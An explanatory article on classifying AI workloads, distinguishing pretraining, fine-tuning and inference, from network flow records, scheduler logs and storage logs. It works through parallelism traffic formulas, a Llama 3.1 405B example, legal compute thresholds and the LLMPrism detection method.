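# Telling AI training from inference and fine-tuning by network traffic and scheduler records

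## What the three workloads do and what an operator can see

Companies that build or run AI models often rent chips from a data-centre operator. The operator does not normally inspect a customer's code or data, but it does record which machines a job occupied, how much data crossed the network between them, and how much went to storage. Workload classification means inferring from such records what kind of job a customer ran. The main kinds of AI job are pretraining (building a model from scratch on a very large body of text), fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model, usually with far less data) and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Reinforcement-learning post-training, in which a model generates attempts at a task and then learns from their scores, mixes inference with training.

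Classification is possible at all because these jobs involve different arithmetic, and the arithmetic determines what data the chips have to exchange and when.

### What the chips compute

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are chunks of about four characters each in English. In a forward pass, the chip turns each token into a row of numbers, combines those numbers with the first layer's weights, and passes the result through the remaining layers in order. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token.

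Inference runs only forward passes, in two phases, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, and the chip stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another forward pass, which uses the cache to avoid processing the earlier tokens again. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but decoding for a single user leaves them mostly idle because the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory to produce each token. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the weights take up 140 GB, according to figures in *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling machine-learning hardware. Services therefore decode for many users at once.

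Training changes the weights, which takes more work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows text from words to network traffic, divides a training step into four phases. The forward pass comes first and ends by comparing the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The size of the error is the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed. Memory rarely holds a whole batch of data, so in the third phase the chip repeats both passes on smaller portions and adds up the gradients. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The next step starts with fresh data and the new weights.

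The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Avesani and colleagues use 20 milliseconds per layer forward and 40 backward in their worked example of a small model on an Nvidia L40S chip. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, so a full training step takes about six.

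Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning run the same training step but differ in where they start and how long they go on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.1 million steps at the published batch sizes. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took 8,500 to 9,000 steps. An observer who saw only a few steps would have little basis for telling the two apart, and would also need the job's length, size and history.

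### How the work spreads over many chips

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model fill 810 GB. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, holds 80 GB. Training also has to store gradients, the optimizer's running statistics and the intermediate results of the forward pass, and Avesani and colleagues put the total at often four to ten times the size of the weights alone. Developers divide the work in four main ways, usually several at once:

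- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model different data and combines the copies' gradients every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer across chips, which must then exchange results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips and passes intermediate results from one group of layers to the next.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. It places the experts on different chips and sends each token to the experts that the model has chosen for it.

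Much of the resulting traffic is collective communication, in which a whole group of chips exchanges data at once. The most important collective operation for recognising training is the all-reduce, which sums data held on many chips and gives every chip the result. Data-parallel training commonly uses it to combine gradients.

Inference can also involve splitting a model across chips, so a split alone doesn't indicate training. A 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision needs at least two H100s just to run, and inference services also use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. In a conventional training run, however, copies of the model must combine their gradients at every step so that each applies the same weight update, while copies that answer users' requests have no gradients to combine and can run without communicating.

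How much of this traffic an operator can observe depends on where it travels. Chips in the same server, or the same rack in newer designs, form a scale-up domain and exchange data over very fast direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink. A switched network called the scale-out fabric connects servers or racks, using either InfiniBand or Ethernet. Avesani and colleagues note that NVLink traffic is hard to inspect without special hardware, while standard tools can capture much of the traffic on an Ethernet fabric. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest and most frequent communication of the four, so developers usually keep it inside the scale-up domain, and its traffic may never reach the switched network. Pipeline and data parallelism tolerate slower links and more often span servers.

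Traffic among a job's chips usually travels on a separate network from everything else. The same tutorial calls the first the backend network and the second the frontend network, which carries training data, saved copies of the model, and monitoring and management traffic.

### Three kinds of record

A switch can keep a flow record of each transfer it forwards, listing the source, destination, start time, number of bytes and duration. An analyst can combine many of these records to work out which machines communicate, how much data they exchange, and in what pattern over time. The records do not contain the data itself or identify the operation behind a transfer, so an analyst has to use the timing and the machines involved to tell whether a burst of a few gigabytes is gradients, intermediate results or a file copy. Flow records also omit traffic inside a scale-up domain.

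The second record is the log kept by the job scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs. It typically lists the account that submitted each job, the number of chips requested, the machines assigned, the start and end times, and whether the job failed or restarted. It does not record what the job computed, and the customer chooses the job's name. If a customer rents a block of machines outright and runs a private scheduler on them, all of that customer's jobs may appear in the operator's log as one long reservation.

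Third, the storage system can log how many bytes each machine read or wrote, and when. Training jobs read data and periodically write checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume. In Meta's run, each chip saved between 1 MB and 4 GB at a checkpoint, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these writes as bursts that saturated the storage network for short periods. The log doesn't show what a file contains, and it omits anything a job stores on its own servers' disks or sends to storage elsewhere.

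Providers already collect much of this information for other purposes. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) surveyed the privacy policies of large and small providers and spoke with people in the industry. They found that providers record hardware configuration and hours of use for billing, and power consumption and network use between machines to keep the service healthy. Some also collect counters from inside each machine, such as how busy a chip's cores and memory are. Providers typically do not collect code, training data or settings such as the batch size, and are unable to inspect them.

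Some of these sources are more trustworthy than others. Heim and colleagues judge billing records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, but think a customer could reshape a job to disguise its network use, though this would probably reduce performance. They also caution that some metadata could expose details of the customer's data, which is a reason to prefer coarse records where they suffice. Their paper proposes that cloud providers use these sources to classify workloads, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists such classification as an unsolved problem.

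### Compute thresholds in law

The distinction matters legally mainly because some rules attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Answering users' questions does not count toward that threshold, although it could involve just as many operations on the same chips at a similar cost. An operator who knows only the number of chip-hours therefore cannot tell whether a customer is approaching the threshold.

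The United States set the first of the three best-known thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, so operators would have had to recognise training runs. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the US Code note reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A newer order, 14409 of June 2026, instead uses a classified benchmarking process to identify the models it covers by their capabilities in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

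The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and remains in the law. The AI Act, as consolidated at 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That presumption classifies the model as one with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office without delay. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness's timetable of the Act. The Commission can also change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

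California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, with an effective date of January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act requires certain developers to publish how they manage risk and to report certain safety incidents. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An operator therefore has to consider the smaller training jobs as well as the largest one.

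### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Testing a classification method requires a job whose details are known, and such jobs are scarce. Avesani and colleagues complain that technical reports on leading models often omit how the developer divided the work, where the chips were located and what network connected them. Meta published nearly all of this for Llama 3.1 405B. The run is old by the standards of late 2026, but it is a better source of numbers than newer runs whose details outsiders can only guess at.

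| Property | Value in the main phase of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion, in 126 layers |
| Chips | 16,384 Nvidia H100s, eight to a server |
| Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | 8, 16 and 128 |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens |
| Tokens per step | about 16.8 million |
| Arithmetic rate per chip | 400 TFLOP/s (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) |
| Utilization (share of peak rate achieved) | 41% |
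| Time per step | about 6.2 seconds, calculated |

The three degrees of parallelism multiply to the number of chips: 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384. One copy of the model occupies 8 × 16 = 128 chips, or 16 servers, and there are 128 copies. The tensor-parallel groups have eight members because a server has eight chips, so their traffic stays on NVLink. This choice isn't specific to Meta, since the simulator in *MLSYSIM* also arrived at eight when it searched for a good configuration of the same model on the same number of chips. Expert parallelism is absent because Meta chose a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, to keep training stable.

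Meta gives the batch as 16M tokens. The exact figure follows from the configuration: each of the 128 copies processes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, which makes 16,777,216. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not list a step time alongside these settings, but the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token supplies one:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (16.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP per step

16,384 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second

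Dividing the first by the second gives about 6.2 seconds. The same rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the full 15.6 trillion tokens. This matches the total Meta reports, which is some evidence that the rule works for this model.

The settings in the table applied to only part of the run. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled the batch size after 252 million tokens of training, and doubled it again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips, for which the same calculation gives a step of about 11.6 seconds. For the final phase, on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which divides a long sequence among chips, and cut the number of data-parallel copies to eight. An operator watching the whole run would have seen its timing change several times, even though the customer and model stayed the same.

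The network was Ethernet, with 400-gigabit-per-second connections and the RoCE protocol, which moves data directly between the memories of different machines. Meta used InfiniBand only for the smaller Llama 3 models, although *MLSYSIM* models this run on it. The cluster had room for about 24,000 chips in eight pods of 3,072, with less network capacity between pods than within them.

At the rate in the table, 16,384 chips would take about 18 days of uninterrupted work to pass the EU's threshold, 67 days to complete the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 177 days to reach California's threshold.

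## Recognising the traffic that training produces

In every step of a training run on a dense model, the same chips exchange the same amounts of data. The model's dimensions set the size of each transfer and the developer's choice of parallelism sets its destination, so anyone who knows both can calculate the traffic before the job starts. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) derives formulas for this traffic and tests them on real runs. The table lists the symbols in the formulas, with values from the main phase of the Llama 3.1 405B run.

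| Symbol | Meaning | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| N | parameters in the model | 405 billion |
| l | layers | 126 |
| h | hidden size: how many numbers represent one token between layers | 16,384 |
| s | tokens in a sequence | 8,192 |
| g | sequences in the whole batch | 2,048 |
| b | sequences in a micro-batch | 1 (assumed) |
| m | micro-batches per copy of the model per step | 16 |
| t, p, d | degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | 8, 16, 128 |
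| e | degree of expert parallelism | none |

A micro-batch is a slice of the batch that goes through the model by itself. If Meta used micro-batches of more than one sequence, the transfers would have been fewer and larger, but the totals per step would have been the same. The formulas assume two bytes per number.

### Tensor parallelism: exchanges within every layer

A step starts with the forward pass, and tensor-parallel traffic starts with the first layer. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each chip in a tensor-parallel group computes only a partial result for a block, so the group needs an all-reduce after each block. Each all-reduce combines h numbers for each of the b × s tokens in the micro-batch, or 2bsh bytes at two bytes per number. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 268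 MB.

Avesani and colleagues call this quantity the payload, to distinguish it from the traffic, which also depends on how the chips carry out the exchange. A common method is the ring all-reduce, in which each chip sends data only to the next chip in a circle. Each chip cuts its data into t pieces. For t − 1 rounds the pieces move around the circle, and each chip adds its own numbers to the piece it has just received. For another t − 1 rounds the finished sums move around until every chip has all of them. A chip sends one piece per round, so for each all-reduce it sends

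2bsh × 2(t − 1)/t bytes.

With eight chips the ring factor is 1.75, which turns the 268 MB payload into 470 MB of traffic per chip.

There are two of these operations per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds another two. Each chip handles l/p layers for each of m micro-batches, so with recomputation it sends this much in a step:

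m × (l/p) × 6 × 2bsh × 2(t − 1)/t bytes

*Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) independently derives the same count of six all-reduces per layer, and adds one for the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without recomputation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, so the count per layer drops from six to four. That gives about 237 GB of traffic per chip in each 6.2-second step. Nearly all of it would have stayed on the NVLink connections inside Meta's servers, where network switches can't record it.

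### Expert parallelism: tokens out and back

Mixture-of-experts models produce another kind of traffic within their layers. A small neural network called the gate selects one or more experts for each token. The chips then exchange tokens in an all-to-all, in which every chip can send a different set of tokens to every other chip. After the experts process the tokens, a second all-to-all returns the results.

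If chip A sends 30 MB of tokens to experts on chip B, and B sends 10 MB to experts on A, then B later returns 30 MB to A and A returns 10 MB to B. In a table with senders as rows and receivers as columns, the return exchange is the transpose of the outward one. Gradients have to visit the same experts that processed the tokens, so the backward pass repeats both exchanges with the same volumes. That makes four exchanges per expert layer, or six with recomputation. Li and colleagues measured the four exchanges in one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that the volumes matched as expected.

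Their volume formula assumes that the gate spreads tokens evenly and sends each token to two experts, the maximum in their model. One exchange then involves

2 × 2gsh/e bytes,

and a full step with recomputation involves (l/2) × 6 times as much, because they put experts in every second layer. Li and colleagues describe the amount for one exchange as the volume between each pair of chips. If g is the whole batch, as in their list of symbols, it makes more sense as the total that each chip sends, since each of the e chips holds only g/e of the sequences.

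The real volumes vary because the gate chooses experts while the job runs. Over the first 500 steps of training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the volumes for different pairs of chips became more similar, as one would expect when training pushes the gate to use its experts evenly. The average volume also rose, because the gating method could send each token to one or two experts and increasingly sent tokens to two.

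Not every such model produces an even mesh of traffic. *MixNet* (2025) reports measurements of Mixtral 8×7B, another mixture-of-experts model, training on 128 chips in a production data centre. The experts' total loads became more similar over time, but heavy traffic still flowed between only a few pairs of chips and remained strongly local. The transpose is a more specific sign of expert parallelism than evenness, provided the records are fine enough to separate one exchange from the next.

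### Pipeline parallelism: transfers between groups of layers

For each micro-batch, a chip sends 2bsh bytes to the chip with the next group of layers, this time without a ring factor because there is one sender and one receiver. During the backward pass, a gradient of the same size travels in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues count one send and one receive per micro-batch for a chip at the start of the pipeline, which gives

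m × 2 × 2bsh bytes

per step. A chip in the middle has neighbours on both sides, so it sends this amount and also receives it. With the Llama settings that would be 8.6 GB in each direction.

In one common setup, each chip in a tensor-parallel group sends a different share of the message, which divides its traffic by t, the number of chips in the group. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses this version of the formula but warns that in some layouts every chip sends a full copy. With t = 8, a Llama transfer falls from 268 MB to 34 MB per chip, and the total for a step to 1.1 GB.

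The other choice is interleaving, in which each chip holds several separate chunks of layers instead of one continuous group. With v chunks, each micro-batch passes through the chip v times, so pipeline traffic rises by a factor of v. Developers accept this because chips spend less time idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Li and colleagues estimate the idle share of a step without interleaving as (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), which would be 48% for the Llama settings. Interleaving divides that share by v. Meta interleaved its pipeline with about eight layers on each chip, so v could not have exceeded eight. The range for divided messages is therefore 1.1 to 8.6 GB per step.

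Pipeline transfers continue through most of the step. In the widely used "1F1B" schedule, once the pipeline is full, each chip alternates between the forward pass of one micro-batch and the backward pass of another. On one of Meta's 400-gigabit connections, which can carry 50 GB per second in each direction, a 34 MB transfer would take about 0.7 milliseconds and a 268 MB transfer about 5.4 milliseconds.

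These transfers usually cross the switched network. *NIXT* (2026), a paper on monitoring collective communication, reports that they did so for a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 H100s.

### Data parallelism: combining the gradients

Once the backward pass has processed the last micro-batch, the copies of the model combine their gradients. Each chip is responsible for N/(pt) parameters, and it exchanges gradients with the chips that hold the same parameters in the other copies. For a ring all-reduce, each chip sends

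(2N/(pt)) × 2(d − 1)/d bytes.

If the developer uses only data parallelism, p and t both equal 1 and the first part becomes 2N. For the Llama run, each chip held gradients for about 3.2 billion parameters, or 6.3 GB. Multiplying that by the ring factor of 1.98 gives 12.6 GB of traffic.

Batch size and sequence length do not appear in this formula, so doubling the tokens per step would leave the gradient traffic unchanged, while the tensor and pipeline traffic would double. The number of copies has little effect, since the ring factor is 1 for two copies and always stays below 2. Gradient traffic therefore depends mostly on the size of the model and how many ways the developer has split it, which makes it useful for estimating model size.

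Many training programs replace the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In the reduce-scatter, each chip receives the summed gradients for only its own share of the parameters. It updates those weights, then sends them to the other copies of the model in the all-gather. A ring all-reduce consists of the same two steps, so the volume of traffic doesn't change as long as every number still takes two bytes.

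Training runs often send more or fewer bytes per number than this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta exchanged gradients at four bytes per number. If the weights took two, the total was about 18.8 GB per step instead of 12.6 GB. Compression reduces the traffic. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a system called ZeRO++ that shrinks each weight from 16 bits to 8 before sending it.

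The gradient exchange may also look like many bursts instead of one. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) traced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model training as 16 copies on 16 chips. Each chip took part in 202 collective operations in a single step, because the program exchanged data layer by layer. There were only 15 kinds of operation, distinguished by features such as size, method and participants, and three of these were negligibly small. Layers with the same dimensions produce exchanges of the same size, so the sequence is long but repetitive.

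In a pipeline, the chips holding the last layers finish their backward pass first and can start exchanging gradients while earlier stages are still computing. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modelled this for a 7-billion-parameter model on an idealised network. Gradient traffic between groups of servers rose in steps as more stages started exchanging gradients, while pipeline traffic formed flat-topped blocks.

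All the copies have to finish the exchange before any of them can start the next step with the new weights. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a production pretraining run on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in which the gradient exchange spanned all 63 servers and one slow server could stall the whole job. According to *Ofan* (2026), a paper on balancing network load, the participants in most collective operations also start at roughly the same time and have equal amounts to send.

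### How well the formulas match real runs

Li and colleagues compared their predictions with eight training set-ups covering five sizes of GPT-style model, from 1.5 to 145 billion parameters. They used three families of Nvidia chips and no more than 64 chips at a time. The predicted computation, communication and idle times were about 95% accurate in most experiments, but the error was 8 to 10% for the 1.3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

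That accuracy depended on information that an operator usually lacks. The researchers knew the model's dimensions and parallelism settings, and they had separately measured how fast the chips computed and communicated. An operator who has to work backwards from the traffic would probably be less accurate.

Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the traffic volume in these experiments. This share may be unusually high, because most of the runs had a data-parallel degree of only two. The 145-billion-parameter run had a degree of one, meaning a single copy of the model and no gradients to combine. Li and colleagues argue that gradient traffic would remain minor at larger scales, since a chip's memory limits the gradient data it can hold. Applying their formulas to the Llama run gives this some support, although the tensor-parallel share falls to between 90 and 95%.

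| Traffic in the Llama run | Sent by each chip per step, calculated | Main path |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 237 GB | inside the server |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.1 to 8.6 GB | switched network |
| Data parallelism | 12.6 to 18.8 GB | switched network |

Other sources give different shares. *Rail-only* (2023), a proposal for a cheaper training network, calculated that tensor parallelism made up over 75% of the data. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) states that data-parallel exchanges dominate, and gives an example where each server sends 14 flows of more than 15 gigabits (about 1.9 GB) per all-reduce. This claim and Li and colleagues' result can both be right if one counts only traffic on the switched network and the other counts all traffic, since in the Llama estimate gradients are a small part of the total but most of what reaches a switch.

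Even on the switched network, gradient exchanges don't always take the largest share of communication time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) profiled the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 benchmark on a cluster in Japan. On 256 chips, pipeline transfers took 91% of the time that the profiled chip spent in communication operations, and gradient exchanges took less than 4%. Li and colleagues had found that tensor parallelism took 85 to 99% of communication time.

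The benchmark's settings explain much of the difference. It had 16 pipeline stages with six chunks of layers on each chip, but only four copies of the model. With GPT-3's hidden size of 12,288 and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formulas give roughly 35 GB of pipeline traffic per step for a chip at the start of the pipeline, compared with 8 GB of gradients. Time in a communication operation can also include waiting for the other chip, so it doesn't directly measure how much data was sent. An analyst therefore can't assume that the largest transfers are gradients without considering how the customer might have divided the model.

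The timing of the traffic is more consistent than these shares. Li and colleagues recorded one chip's traffic during the 145-billion-parameter run and saw a regular "on-off" pattern, in which transfers alternated with computation. Each step contained two blocks of communication per micro-batch, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. Each block contained several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer, and the durations repeated from block to block.

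A switch would record a sparser version of this pattern, since most of the "on" time comes from traffic inside the server. Training several copies of the model would also require exchanging gradients between them, which that run did not do. On Meta's connections, exchanging the Llama gradients would have taken at least 0.25 to 0.38 seconds of each 6.2-second step, compared with a few milliseconds or less for a pipeline transfer.

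Quiet periods vary a lot in length between jobs. Li and colleagues also examined production traces of five unnamed models, trained on 384 to 1,664 chips. Communication took up at most 20% of a step for one model and as much as 55% for another.

### What operators have observed

Network engineers had described much of this before the formulas appeared. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) listed three properties that made Meta's training traffic hard to route. The traffic had low entropy, meaning far fewer, less varied and more repetitive flows than ordinary data-centre traffic. It switched on and off within milliseconds. It also included very large "elephant flows", each of which could use the full speed of a server's network connection during a burst.

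Alibaba's engineers gave a similar description in 2024. *Alibaba HPN*, @Scale's summary of their work, says that general cloud computing generates millions of small flows, typically below 10 gigabits per second, while language-model training produces a few periodic bursts on each server, for example at 400 gigabits per second.

The traffic has low entropy because of how developers divide the work. A chip in a ring sends to one neighbour, and a chip in a pipeline communicates with the stages on either side of it. *Rail-only* calculated that over 99% of the possible pairs of chips in a large run exchange nothing. Collective groups also stay small as jobs grow. Gangidi and colleagues note that the largest group has hundreds of chips even in a job with tens of thousands. The Llama run, with 128 copies, is consistent with this.

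The type of exchange affects the number of connections too. In 128-chip jobs at Meta, each chip averaged 15 connections for all-to-all exchanges and 4 for all-reduces. Meta's all-to-all traffic came largely from recommendation models, and the paper's survey of about 30,000 jobs from late 2023 left out language models. An all-to-all pattern is therefore not enough to identify a mixture-of-experts language model.

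Operators can also change the number of flows. Meta (2024) reported that spreading messages over more connections helped switches balance the load and improved all-reduce performance by up to 40%. A threshold for "few flows" that works on one operator's network could therefore fail on another's, or on the same network after a change in routing.

*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2026) supports the earlier descriptions with measurements from a real trace of an 18-billion-parameter model training on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. The traffic was repetitive, with 65,870 cases of flows competing for the same links but only 1,488 distinct patterns among them. Flow rates were also steady for almost 99% of the time analysed. This is compatible with bursty traffic, because a large transfer can start abruptly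 and then run at a nearly constant speed until it ends.

Training traffic isn't always as symmetrical in practice as in theory. Konishi and colleagues observed one 64-server job in which all eight network ports on a server peaked at about 22.6 GB per second. In a 32-server job, six ports reached about 18.9 GB per second and the other two only about 8 GB per second. The researchers did not identify the cause, though the connections inside the server showed the same imbalance. A rule that required every chip to send exactly the same amount would not have recognised the 32-server job as training.

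Those peaks are averages over about 60 seconds, and they combine both directions of a connection that can carry 100 GB per second in total. Konishi and colleagues warn that such averages hide bursts of less than a second. How much they hide depends on the traffic. For *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, on a test network. Measured over 5-millisecond intervals, the traffic peaked at 60 times its average rate. The bursts corresponded to the model's layers and varied in size with the number of parameters in each.

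The Llama run would have looked unremarkable on a counter read once a minute. Each reading would have averaged nearly ten steps, showing 2.2 to 4.4 GB per second leaving each chip's network port, or about 4 to 9% of its capacity. Individual gradient exchanges could still have used the port's full capacity.

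## Finding jobs and step times in switch records

A second weakness of port counters is that they combine the traffic of every job using the port or switch. Konishi and colleagues could not divide their switches' byte counts among jobs, and the totals around one job's peak also included traffic from a six-server job in the same part of the network. Flow records keep the source and destination of each transfer, so an analyst can work out which chips belong to the same job and then look for the training step in that job's traffic.

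LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues described in May 2025, finds both jobs and step times in switch records. They deployed it on a production platform where many customers trained language models, to help the operator diagnose slow jobs without changing the customers' software. It needs flow records and a list of which chips are in which server. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that data centres built for language models typically give each GPU its own network card, so an address in a flow record usually identifies a single chip.

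### From flows to jobs, steps and labels

LLMPrism starts by linking any two chips that exchange a flow. Chips linked directly or through other chips form a cluster. Separate training jobs have no reason to exchange data, so a cluster should not contain chips from two jobs.

However, one job can produce several clusters because some of its traffic never reaches a switch. With tensor parallelism inside each server, a chip usually communicates across the network only with chips that hold the same slice of each layer. Chips that hold different slices communicate over NVLink, which flow records omit. LLMPrism therefore merges clusters that occupy the same servers.

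In the Llama 3.1 405B run, linking chips by their flows would probably have produced eight clusters, one for each tensor-parallel slice. Each cluster would have held 16 × 128 = 2,048 chips, one from each server. Merging the clusters would have recovered the full 16,384-chip job.

LLMPrism next divides the traffic into training steps. For each pair of chips, it puts the flows in time order and applies change-point detection, which uses statistical methods to find where a sequence's behaviour shifts. Flows within a burst follow one another quickly, so a much longer gap suggests that a new step has begun.

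LLMPrism then labels each pair as data-parallel or pipeline-parallel by counting the distinct sizes of its flows. Pipeline neighbours exchange the same amount of data for every micro-batch, so their flows should all be the same size. Data-parallel pairs exchange gradients, usually in flows of several sizes, because different parts of the model have different numbers of parameters.

Some labels will be wrong, for example if the records miss a few flows, so LLMPrism checks the labels against each other. If chip X exchanges gradients with Y, and Y with Z, then all three hold the same part of the model. X and Z therefore cannot be pipeline neighbours, since those hold different layers. If a pair of chips is labelled as pipeline but a chain of data-parallel pairs connects them, LLMPrism changes the label to data-parallel.

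With the labels in place, the end of each gradient exchange can mark the end of a step, so the step time is the time from the end of one exchange to the end of the next.

### An example with eight chips

Suppose a job runs on two servers, A and B, with four chips each. The developer has made two copies of the model, divided each copy into two pipeline stages, and split each stage between two chips by tensor parallelism. A developer would normally choose a tidier layout than the one below, but this one sends both pipeline and gradient traffic through the switch.

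| Part of the model | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | A1, A2 | B3, B4 |
| Second half of the layers | B1, B2 | A3, A4 |

Each step has four micro-batches. The switch records these flows:

| Pairs of chips | Flows per pair in each step | Flow sizes |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, A4–B4 | 8 | 20 MB |
| A1–B3, A2–B4, A3–B1, A4–B2 | 6 | 45, 120 and 300 MB |

No flow in the switch records connects an odd-numbered chip to an even-numbered one, because traffic between them is tensor-parallel and stays inside the servers. The first pass therefore finds two clusters, one of A1, A3, B1 and B3 and one of A2, A4, B2 and B4. Both clusters occupy servers A and B, so LLMPrism merges them into one job of eight chips.

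The gradient flows from A1 to B3 end 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 seconds after the recording starts, then at 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0 seconds, and so on. The gaps between these times are 0.1, 0.1, 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds. The 2.8-second gap separates two steps. The last flows in the two bursts end 3.0 seconds apart, which is the step time.

The pairs in the first row of the table have one flow size and get the pipeline label. Those in the second row have three sizes and get the data-parallel label. All eight labels are correct. The connectivity check could not have corrected a wrong one, because with only two copies of the model, each data-parallel group has two members and no third chip to complete a chain.

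Suppose the developer adds a third copy of the model on server C, where C1 holds the same part as A1 and B3. If the records included only the 300 MB flows between A1 and C1, and missed the pair's other flows, that pair would wrongly get the pipeline label. The links from A1 to B3 and from B3 to C1 would show that the pair is data-parallel.

The example also shows how the merging rule can fail. Two customers could each run a four-chip job on these servers, one on the odd-numbered chips and the other on the even-numbered chips. If each job had two copies and two pipeline stages, with no tensor parallelism, the switch would record the same pattern, and merging clusters by server would combine the two jobs into one. The scheduler's log could tell the two cases apart if it listed the chips assigned to each customer. LLMPrism also can't find a job that fits inside one server, because the job's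 chips exchange no flows through the switch.

### How accurate LLMPrism was

Jiang and colleagues tested the three main outputs separately.

| Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jobs | 2,880 GPUs, one minute of flows | 19 jobs found |
| Labelling pairs | five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each | 100% correct, or 96% without the connectivity check |
| Timing steps | one job of 1,024 GPUs | error below 0.3% |

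Finding jobs from one minute of data is useful on a busy platform. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the containers (isolated software environments that hold customers' jobs) on Alibaba's cloud last less than an hour. Timing the steps may require more than a minute of data. One minute of the Llama run would have contained nine complete steps, but Liu and colleagues describe a typical step on their platform as lasting about 30 seconds, so a minute would contain only two and show little repetition.

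The perfect labelling score covers many pairs of chips but only five jobs, all from one platform. Pairs within a job share the same model, training software and parallelism settings, so if the method works for one pair, it will probably work for most. The result is closer to five successful trials than to thousands. The timing result is precise but comes from just one job. An error of 0.3% in a 6.2-second Llama step would be about 19 milliseconds, far smaller than other uncertainties in an estimate of training compute.

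None of these tests checked whether a job was training. The platform hosted training, and LLMPrism assumes that the jobs it analyzes are training jobs. If an inference service exchanged data between servers, LLMPrism could still group its chips and give each pair one of the two labels, but the labels would be meaningless.

Training can also produce traffic that fits neither label. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) built DLNetBench for *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*. The benchmark performs the exchanges training would require but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. Its version of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8×7B combines data, pipeline and expert parallelism. Each chip takes part in all-reduces of 905 and 201 MB, pipeline transfers of 33.6 MB, and all-to-all exchanges of 8 MB.

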